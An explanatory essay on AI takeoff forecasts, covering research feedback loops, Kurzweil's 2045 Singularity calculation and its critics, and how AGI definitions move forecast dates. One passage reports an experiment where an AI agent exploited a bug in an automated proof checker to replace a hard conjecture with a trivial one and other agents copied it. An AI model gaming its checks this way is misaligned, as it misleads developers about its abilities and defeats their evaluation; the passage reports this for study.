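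Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. With a return of 0.7, keeping up the pace after each doubling requires 2.7 times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes longer. With a return of 1.2, it requires only 1.8 times as many, so the next doubling comes sooner.

Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to sustain Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of researchers, and the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times over the period, so there were about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers. If chips had been able to do the research, each doubling of transistors would have supplied far more researchers than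 the next one required.

### Is AI already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI now meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured its ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which they put at about 15% more effort per point. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

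Recent progress seems to fall short of the doubling every 4.5 points that the loop requires. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would put AI further below the threshold. But changing another input could reverse the result. Their efficiency figure comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. A 2026 estimate for the whole process finds that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1. Research effort would then need to double only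 every 9.4 points, and the survey figure would meet that threshold.

Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but they think the effect of each additional point is growing and do not rule out such an acceleration soon.

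### Estimates of the interval

Researchers who estimate how long the transition would take measure different periods. In his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do 100%. That period ends at a demanding form of AGI, so it excludes the step beyond it. With his original settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that updating the model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

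Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined a later stage in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They start counting when AI has fully automated research on AI software, and they assume no additional chips. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Whether ten years of progress would be enough to reach superintelligence depends on how it is defined.

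The AI Futures Model has milestones for the whole period from automated coding to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and can automate all AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
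| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least equals the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Is ahead of the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Forecasters often call the time until an early milestone "timelines" and the time from there to superintelligence "takeoff". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only timelines, because its model does not distinguish research judgement from software engineering skill.

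Eli Lifland, who helped create the AI Futures Model, ran it with his own settings and got a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, a 43% chance within three years, and a median of about five years. His personal forecast is faster, with a 30% chance within a year, a 60% chance within three years, and a median of two years. He adjusted the results mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production, and because AI researchers could switch to work that needs less computing. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median is a year and a half.

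In the fastest simulations, AI gets better at choosing experiments more quickly than useful ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's settings, there is a 38% chance that this effect alone makes each doubling of ability quicker than the last. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more chips are available. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had a superhuman coder, an automated AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of each other. That is still possible in the newer model, but at the fast end of the range.

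None of the five milestones is called AGI. An automated coder might be very bad at law or teaching, while an AI that equals the top experts is far above the median person. Lifland counts his two years to superintelligence from the automated coder, which comes earlier than the expert-level AI, so someone who uses "AGI" for the expert-level AI should expect a shorter wait.

The model also mainly simulates AI research. Its definition of superintelligence depends on converting research ability into general ability, and the AI Futures Project describes that conversion as very rough. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts.

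### What could slow the loop?

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If a company replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones but bought no more chips, it could not run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. The AI researchers might choose experiments better or learn more from small ones. A central disagreement is how far that could make up for a shortage of chips. A 2025 study of how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing was inconclusive.

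A shortage of chips may also limit the value of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements worked best in very large training runs. If training runs stop growing, later improvements may add little. AI companies could use their rising revenue to buy more chips, but building factories and power stations takes much longer than changing code. Local opposition can also slow construction. It contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

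Progress can stall when AI improves some parts of the work but not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for the first by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the first process can save at most another half unit. Cunningham and colleagues think such limits are likely to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI can improve the other process.

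A lack of new training data could have a similar effect, although some systems can generate their own. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But a game has a clear winner, and it is harder to judge whether an essay or a business plan is good enough to learn from.

Physical experiments set another limit. An AI might propose a drug in a minute, but testing it would still take as long as cells take to grow and patients take to respond. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if superintelligence requires new scientific concepts, progress may be only as fast as people and machines can test those concepts in the real world. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Better hypotheses and accurate simulations would reduce the number of experiments needed, but not to zero. Large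 groups of AI systems might surpass human organisations even if no single system could discover such concepts.

Developers may also struggle to tell whether a new system is better than the last. People cannot easily check work beyond their ability, and an AI may find ways to score well without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If developers used such a test to choose each new generation of AI, they might select for cheating. But some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, so AI might help catch such failures.

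Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to start in coding and mathematics, partly because that work is easier to check than most other work. AI could become rapidly better at designing algorithms while its progress in medicine, management or teaching barely changed. A developer might then have a superintelligent AI researcher but not general superintelligence. Other fields could still catch up quickly if that AI researcher discovered a much more efficient way to learn from experience, because the same method might work in them too.

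## What is the Singularity, and how did Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

People use "the Singularity" to mean three things, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He complained that people often conflate them.

Accelerating change means that people use technology to make more technology, so the pace of change keeps rising. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which people can use to predict when a technology will arrive. The event horizon is the point at which minds smarter than ours appear. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict what happens afterwards, because only an equally smart mind could know what those minds would do. The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback argument, in which each generation of machines designs a better one.

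The basic versions of these ideas support each other, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong versions conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both other schools. If the event horizon is real, nobody can make such a prediction. If there is an intelligence explosion, machines will improve chips much faster than the human engineers whose work produced the trend.

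Only the accelerating change view supplies a date by its own method. Dating the event horizon requires a separate argument about when the first superhuman mind will appear. The growth equation for an intelligence explosion gives the time from the start of the process, so a forecaster has to find the starting date elsewhere.

### Vinge's date range

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in this sense, though he did not use it first. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a recollection that John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea.

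Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The range covers AI and three other routes: computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. A person with a good enough brain implant could make his forecast come true without any machine reaching AGI.

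He did not try to date anything after that. Once superhuman intelligence exists, he argued, "our models must be discarded". He could only offer analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the animals, for what might follow a month or even a day later.

That is probably too pessimistic about prediction. A chess beginner can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. Kurzweil makes a similar point in *The Singularity Is Near* when he notes that physicists understand black holes fairly well without having been inside one.

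Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

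### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on pattern recognition since the 1960s, defines the Singularity much more broadly than Vinge. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their technology and to live as long as they want.

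Kurzweil's main argument is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computers become more useful, companies spend more on improving them. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that computer speed for a given price doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year after that.

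An appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* expresses the law mathematically. Let V be the computing speed that a given amount of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates. If it accumulates at a rate proportional to V, then:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V = c₁ × c₂ × W

This is the growth equation with p equal to 1, so knowledge and computing speed both double at fixed intervals. If spending on research also grows exponentially, the intervals get shorter, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. Neither kind of growth becomes infinite at a finite date. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not expect infinite rates of change.

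The model leaves out diminishing returns. It assumes that a computer adds as much to knowledge when people know a lot as when they know very little. The growing number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law suggests otherwise. The doublings could therefore slow unless spending rises fast enough to compensate.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology in general, where he thinks the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the 21st century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One way to get this figure is to assume that progress runs at twice the 2000 rate in the first decade, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which adds up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. The larger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress in a way that would let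 someone check either number.

### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI would arrive around 2029. He argued that it would need hardware as powerful as a brain and software that reproduces the brain's methods. Scientists would learn those methods by scanning brains and modelling them region by region. He used the Turing test to define human-level AI, and compared passing it to matching an average educated person.

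In Kurzweil's forecast, machines that reach human-level intelligence would gain access to their own designs and improve them in ever shorter cycles. Meanwhile, robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain and connect it to computers, making people more intelligent too. The Singularity would come in 2045, about 16 years after human-level AI.

He obtains that date from a calculation about hardware:

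1. A computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does.
2. There are about 10^10 people, so all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. The population was about six billion when he wrote, so he rounded up.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
4. The world will spend about $10^12, or a trillion dollars, on computing each year. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, which together provide 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second.
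5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's spending will provide 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35.
6. Dividing 10^35 by 10^26 gives 10^9, so the computing power added in that year will be a billion times that of all human brains.

The arithmetic is correct, but the fourth step is surprising. By the early 2030s, each year's new computers would have as much computing power as all human brains on Earth combined. Kurzweil says this will not be the Singularity, because it does not yet represent a "profound expansion of our intelligence". He reserves the word for the billionfold level, but gives no reason for choosing a billion instead of a thousand or a million.

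*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's argument step by step. Its main objection is that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not themselves be a profound and disruptive transformation. It grants that a billion might be a reasonable upper limit, a level by which something disruptive should certainly have happened.

AI Impacts also notes that the calculation compares existing brains with the computers made in one year, instead of all the computers in use. If output doubles every year and computers last four years, the total in use is about 1.9 times the latest year's output (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), so counting all of them would bring the date forward by less than a year.

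### How the multiple and the growth rate set the date

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second requires 30 doublings. To fit them between 2032 and 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months. Kurzweil put the rate at about once a year when he wrote, though he expected it to increase. He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 calculations per second for $1,000, if people used specialised chips and borrowed idle computers over the internet. Starting from that figure requires only 20 doublings, or one every eight months, but it would also mean that each year's new computing had a thousand times the capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s.

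Computing power per dollar has doubled less than once a year since 2005. According to Kurzweil, a dollar in about 2023 bought 11,200 times as much computing power as when the first book appeared. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. Annual doubling would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

The table starts from his lower estimate, in which new computing capacity in 2032 equals that of all human brains, and keeps annual spending at a trillion dollars.

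| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 1,000 times | 2036 | 2042 | 2045 |
| 1 million times | 2041 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 1 billion times | 2045 | 2062 | 2072 |

Setting the threshold at a billion times human intelligence, rather than at equality with it, delays the Singularity by 13 years at the pace Kurzweil needs for his 2045 date, and by 40 years at the pace he reports for 2005 to 2023. Someone could therefore accept his figures for the brain, the population and the budget, and still place the Singularity anywhere from 2032 to 2072.

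Errors in estimating how much computation is needed to simulate the brain matter less. Kurzweil mentions that simulating every detail of its neurons might take 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^16. Computing power would have to double about ten more times to make up this thousandfold difference, which would delay the date by about four years at his pace, or ten years with annual doubling.

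Counting better algorithms as well as better chips could restore the faster pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, with both included, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so the amount of AI work a dollar buys doubles every six months or faster. Thirty doublings at six months each take 15 years, which would put the billionfold level in 2047. But Kurzweil's calculation counts raw operations rather than AI work. If he used this estimate, he would also have to explain why algorithms will keep improving at that rate for another two decades.

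### Where recursive self-improvement comes in

Kurzweil's description of the Singularity centers on machines that redesign themselves faster and faster, until people without enhanced brains can no longer follow technical progress. He says that this point "will mark the Singularity". But his calculation of the date uses only a price for computing, a budget and a count of brains, so it doesn't explicitly model AI that improves AI. The trend in computing prices includes some feedback, since engineers have long used computers to design computers, but not the sudden increase that might follow once machines can do the engineers' whole job.

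Yudkowsky described this conflict. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and starts an intelligence explosion, a hardware trend set by human engineers is a poor guide to 2045. Lifland's median estimate is two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, so a coder in 2029 would put superintelligence in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil accepts the logic of runaway AI but expects a delay. He asks the reader to imagine a hundred people from a shopping mall trying to improve human intelligence. They would not get far, even if they could think faster and remember more. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million of them working at high speed would eventually produce a rapid acceleration. A machine that has just passed the Turing test is more like the people from the mall, so he expects an "era of consolidation" while machines acquire the necessary skills and knowledge.

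The example gives a good reason for some delay, but not for 16 years. Developers can copy a trained machine, and because AI's abilities are so uneven, the first machine to match an average person at everything might already be an excellent engineer.

The later date makes more sense if the Singularity is a change in people, because an AI could become superintelligent years before anyone found a safe way to connect it to a brain. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and gain "millions of times" the computing power that biology gave them. The publisher's summary puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s and the Singularity in 2045.

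But the required multiple has fallen. If every person gained a million times their biological computing power, the total would be a million times that of all human brains, a thousandth of what he asked for in 2005. On his original calculation, the world would add that much computing in about 2041. He has still kept the date, and The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the second book, quotes his forecast that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". One can argue that connecting brains to computers takes extra time, but then the date depends on medicine and nanotechnology, and the hardware calculation no longer determines it.

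### Do the curves continue?

Part of Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the web. On logarithmic scales, the points form a roughly straight line.

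One objection is that Kurzweil chose the milestones himself. He responded by combining 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which show the same pattern. He also cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who grouped the events from 13 lists into 28 clusters to remove differences in dating.

Combining lists removes the quirks of each one, but not a bias they all share. People know and care more about recent history, so they divide it more finely. Someone listing the turning points of their own life might choose events from 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Each gap would be half the one before, so the chart would show the same steady acceleration even though the person's life had not sped up. A historian who drew such a chart in 1900 could have found acceleration towards 1900.

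Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted them with both an exponential curve and an S-shaped one, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He preferred the S-shaped curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. The first half of an S-curve closely resembles an exponential, so data from that half cannot be used to determine which curve is right.

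Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limits. Electromechanical calculators gave way to later devices and eventually to transistors, while the price of computing kept falling. This is good evidence that the trend can continue after one technology reaches its limits, but it does not guarantee that the transistor will have a successor, or that one will arrive soon enough to continue the trend.

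Critics have disputed more than Moore's law. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves concentrated on software. They argued that human-level AI requires a scientific understanding of the mind, and that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. They called this the "complexity brake". They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

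Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome contains it. He estimated in his 2005 book that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons, only once, and that wiring repeats billions of times. The genome's size limits how much information the initial design can contain, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the design is to understand, since a short set of instructions can have very complicated results. By Kurzweil's own estimate, a brain's complexity also grows about a billionfold as it interacts with the world.

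AI has since improved by a route that neither side emphasised. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text, without first explaining how people think or copying the brain region by region. This weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that developers must understand the mind first. It also means that the brain models behind Kurzweil's 2029 forecast contributed little to the progress that has made the forecast look more plausible.

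### From more computing to more intelligence

Kurzweil equates a billion times as much computing with intelligence that is "one billion times more powerful". The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this kind of inference in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He points out that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that slow parts of the research process hold back the rest, and that physical limits eventually stop hardware from improving. He thinks such an extraordinary hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

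If each doubling of computing adds 50 points to a chess program's rating, a billionfold increase would add 1,500 points. That is a very large gain, but far less than a billion times the original rating. However, whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so 1,500 points multiplies them by more than 5,000. Thorstad's point still refutes the assumption that intelligence grows in step with computing, but it does not show that the gains would be small in practice.

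The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument that does not depend on computing trends. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he argued that people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. War, disaster or a decision to stop could prevent any of these steps.

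The second step needs what he calls an extendible method, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes as one "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot adjust it to have ever cleverer children. An exact copy of a brain might have the same problem, because even if it thought faster than the original, its makers might have no idea how to improve it. Kurzweil expects engineers to understand the brain's algorithms well enough to refine and extend them, which would make the method extendible.

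Chalmers deliberately allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so his argument could be right without supporting a date of 2045. Thorstad's main reply is that even an extendible method may bring smaller improvements each time, so a series of better machines might not lead to one far more intelligent than humans.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of the Singularity in economic statistics. He asked whether growth was about to accelerate sharply as computing became cheaper. That depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour. If it replaces them easily, businesses respond to a halving of its price by buying more than twice as much, so its share of the economy grows. Otherwise, its share shrinks as the price falls.

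An approaching Singularity should therefore show up as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, among other signs. Most of Nordhaus's tests for such signs were negative. Where the tests were positive, the trends were so slow that they would take about a century to reach the necessary level, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near.

Nordhaus wrote before companies began using language models, so his data don't cover what has happened since. His tests would also detect a change only after businesses had adopted the technology. The tests are good evidence against the idea that cheaper computing alone was already causing an economic take-off, but weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do most research.

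### How Kurzweil's forecasts have done

Kurzweil often cites his own record. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter that shares its title with Amodei's essay, reports that in 2010 he rated his predictions 86% accurate, and that some independent estimates are much lower. Such percentages depend on how generously someone grades vague statements, and they count easy predictions along with hard ones. The forecasts that support his dates for AI and the Singularity are a more useful test.

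| Forecast from 2005 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10^16 calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | About 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Computing power per dollar doubles about every year | From 2005 | One doubling every 16 months to about 2023 |
| Effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Not achieved |
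| Nanotechnology that can build products molecule by molecule | About 2025 | Not achieved |
| A computer passes the Turing test and matches human intelligence | 2029 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was the one most directly connected to his 2045 calculation. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics processor released that year for $699, performed about 3 × 10^13 standard operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13, less than 1/200 of what he predicted. The less precise arithmetic that many AI programs use would narrow the gap but not close it. At one doubling every 16 months, a 200-fold shortfall takes about ten years to make up.

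His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better. The August 2025 Metaculus median of July 2032 is only three years later, although that question uses different tests from his. Even if he turns out to be right about 2029, he mispredicted the two trends from which he derived the date, the price of hardware and the progress of brain research.

The missed forecast for nanotechnology matters more for 2045. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before human-level AI and to supply the tiny robots that would link brains to computers around 2030. In 2024 he still relied on it for the merger that now defines his Singularity. Superintelligent AI might invent the technology quickly, but doctors would still need years to find out whether the devices work safely inside living brains, and cheaper computers would not shorten that time.

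## How does changing a definition move a forecast date?

A stricter definition of AGI moves the forecast date later, just as a higher threshold did for Kurzweil's Singularity. This follows logically, but the length of the delay depends on how fast AI is improving at whatever the stricter definition adds.

### When one definition contains another

Let A and B be two definitions of AGI, and suppose that any AI that meets A also meets B. For example, A might require AI to do every human task, including physical ones, while B requires only most computer work. On the day A comes true, B must also be true, but B may have come true years earlier. So for any year t:

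P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t)

Here P is the probability a forecaster gives. A's probability is never higher than B's, so it cannot reach 50% before B's does. A's median date therefore cannot be earlier than B's. The same applies to the years in which the forecaster is 10% or 90% confident.

Adding a requirement to a definition can delay the forecast date or leave it unchanged, but can't bring it forward. A forecaster whose median date for AI that can do most desk work is 2035 can't consistently give 2033 for AI that can do most desk work and most manual work. The same applies to requiring reliability, low cost or deployment. Adding an alternative way to meet the definition has the opposite effect. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes several conditions, any of which is enough, so its date can't be later than the date for any single condition.

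To work out how long the delay is, which the inequality doesn't show, the forecaster has to estimate how likely AI is to meet the extra requirement once it meets the rest of the definition. For example, the requirement might be that AI costs less than the people it replaces.

| Year | Chance that AI can do most desk work | Chance that it is also cheaper, if it can | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
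| 2035 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 2040 | 70% | 80% | 56% |

The median date moves from 2035 to about 2039. If the forecaster were almost certain that such an AI would be cheap, the date would hardly move.

Adding a requirement to a definition can also leave a forecast with no median date. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will eventually be able to do every job, and a 60% chance that governments would then allow it to. If the definition requires AI to be at work in every job, the chance of ever meeting it is 48%, so the forecast never reaches 50%. This person might sound like a sceptic when asked for a date, despite being fairly confident about the technology.

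The rule applies only to dates from a single forecaster. An optimist with a strict definition may well give an earlier date than a pessimist with a loose one. The rule also doesn't help when neither definition contains the other, as with Amodei's "powerful AI" and AGI in the Charter's sense, so either of those could come first.

### How much time a higher bar adds

If AI improves at a steady rate, the delay is easy to calculate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose this length doubles every D months. A definition that requires tasks k times as long then delays the date by:

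delay = D × log₂(k)

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to multiply something by k. Requiring tasks eight times as long adds three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose one forecaster defines AGI as an AI that can complete tasks that take a person a working week (40 hours), while another sets the threshold at a working year (2,000 hours). The second definition requires tasks 50 times as long, which is about 5.6 doublings.

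Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the period since 2019 was about seven months.

| Doubling time | Delay from requiring a working year instead of a working week |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.4 years |
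| 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 years |

Nobody can yet check this calculation against reliable data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and even a working week is much longer than that. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that METR mainly measures software and research-engineering tasks. An AI that can complete a year-long programming project might still be unable to run a school for a year.

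The doubling time may also change. If it starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay falls from about 23 months to about 18. If each doubling takes 10% more time than the last, the delay rises to about 29 months.

These delays are short compared with the gaps between many published forecasts. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles 60 times in 20 years. For task length alone to explain a 20-year difference, the stricter forecaster would have to require tasks about a billion billion times as long. At seven months per doubling, the tasks would still have to be about 20 billion times as long. Two forecasters whose dates differ by 20 years must therefore disagree about whether the trend will continue, or one of them must require something the trend does not measure, such as manual work or widespread adoption.

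The same formula works for other requirements if they follow a steady trend. For example, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload halves every six months or faster. If an AI can do a job but costs ten times as much as a person, its cost must halve about 3.3 times to match the person's. Requiring equal cost therefore makes the forecast date at most about 20 months later.

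AI can make progress on several requirements at once, so the delays from each don't simply add up. If AI could do most desk work in 2029 and robots could do most manual work in 2034, a definition that required both would be met in 2034. If a stricter desk-work requirement were met in 2031 instead, the date would still be 2034. This is one reason why two very different definitions can produce the same forecast.

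### A new yardstick for an old definition

A forecast date can also move when the definition stays the same but the forecaster changes how they estimate when AI will meet it. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explains that AI meets this definition when the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

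No company has faced this choice, so the group used METR's time horizon as a measurable proxy. Each forecaster chose the task length they thought an automated coder would need to handle. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his requirement from three years to one.

That is a reduction of about 1.6 doublings. On a steady trend, it would bring the date forward by about five months if each doubling takes 89 days, six months if it takes four months, or 11 months if it takes seven months. The AI Futures Model is more complicated because it uses the task length to set how much effective computing power an automated coder requires.

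Kokotajlo changed his mind about what an AI has to be able to do before a company would be willing to do without its engineers. His definition of an automated coder still requires that willingness. His new view is an empirical claim that could be wrong, since an AI that can finish one-year projects might still need engineers to decide what to build. In that case, the automated coder would arrive later than he expects.

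If the group had instead defined an automated coder as an AI that completes three-year tasks, and later shortened that to one-year tasks, the date would have moved by the same amount even if the group's views about AI stayed the same. A reader who sees only the old and new dates cannot tell whether the group changed its definition or its views.

### Tasks and occupations, 69 years apart

The best-known survey evidence on definitions comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 survey in a journal in October 2025. Its combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

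This 69-year gap may not be the effect of a higher bar. For both questions, respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, contrary to the RAND report's account. They also had to ignore any work for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and compare unaided machines with human workers on quality and cost.

The main difference is that HLMI refers to every task and full automation to every occupation. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. By the rule for nested definitions, full automation should then come no later than HLMI. Survey respondents forecast it later, so a stricter definition can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues likewise argue that reaching HLMI would seem to mean that full automation had already arrived or was close, and they don't know why the forecasts differ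 so much.

The difference between an occupation and its tasks doesn't seem large enough to justify a 69-year gap. A head teacher has to notice which tasks need doing, put them in order and live with the consequences for years, so machines might do every task on a list and still be unable to do the job. But noticing and ordering seem to be tasks too, so a question about "every task" should include them. Even if it doesn't, machines would only have to learn to combine tasks they can already do better and more cheaply than people.

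No respondent contradicted themselves in this way, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people. It received 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. The raw answers, before any curve fitting, show the same gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

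The same thing has happened every time AI Impacts has run the survey.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

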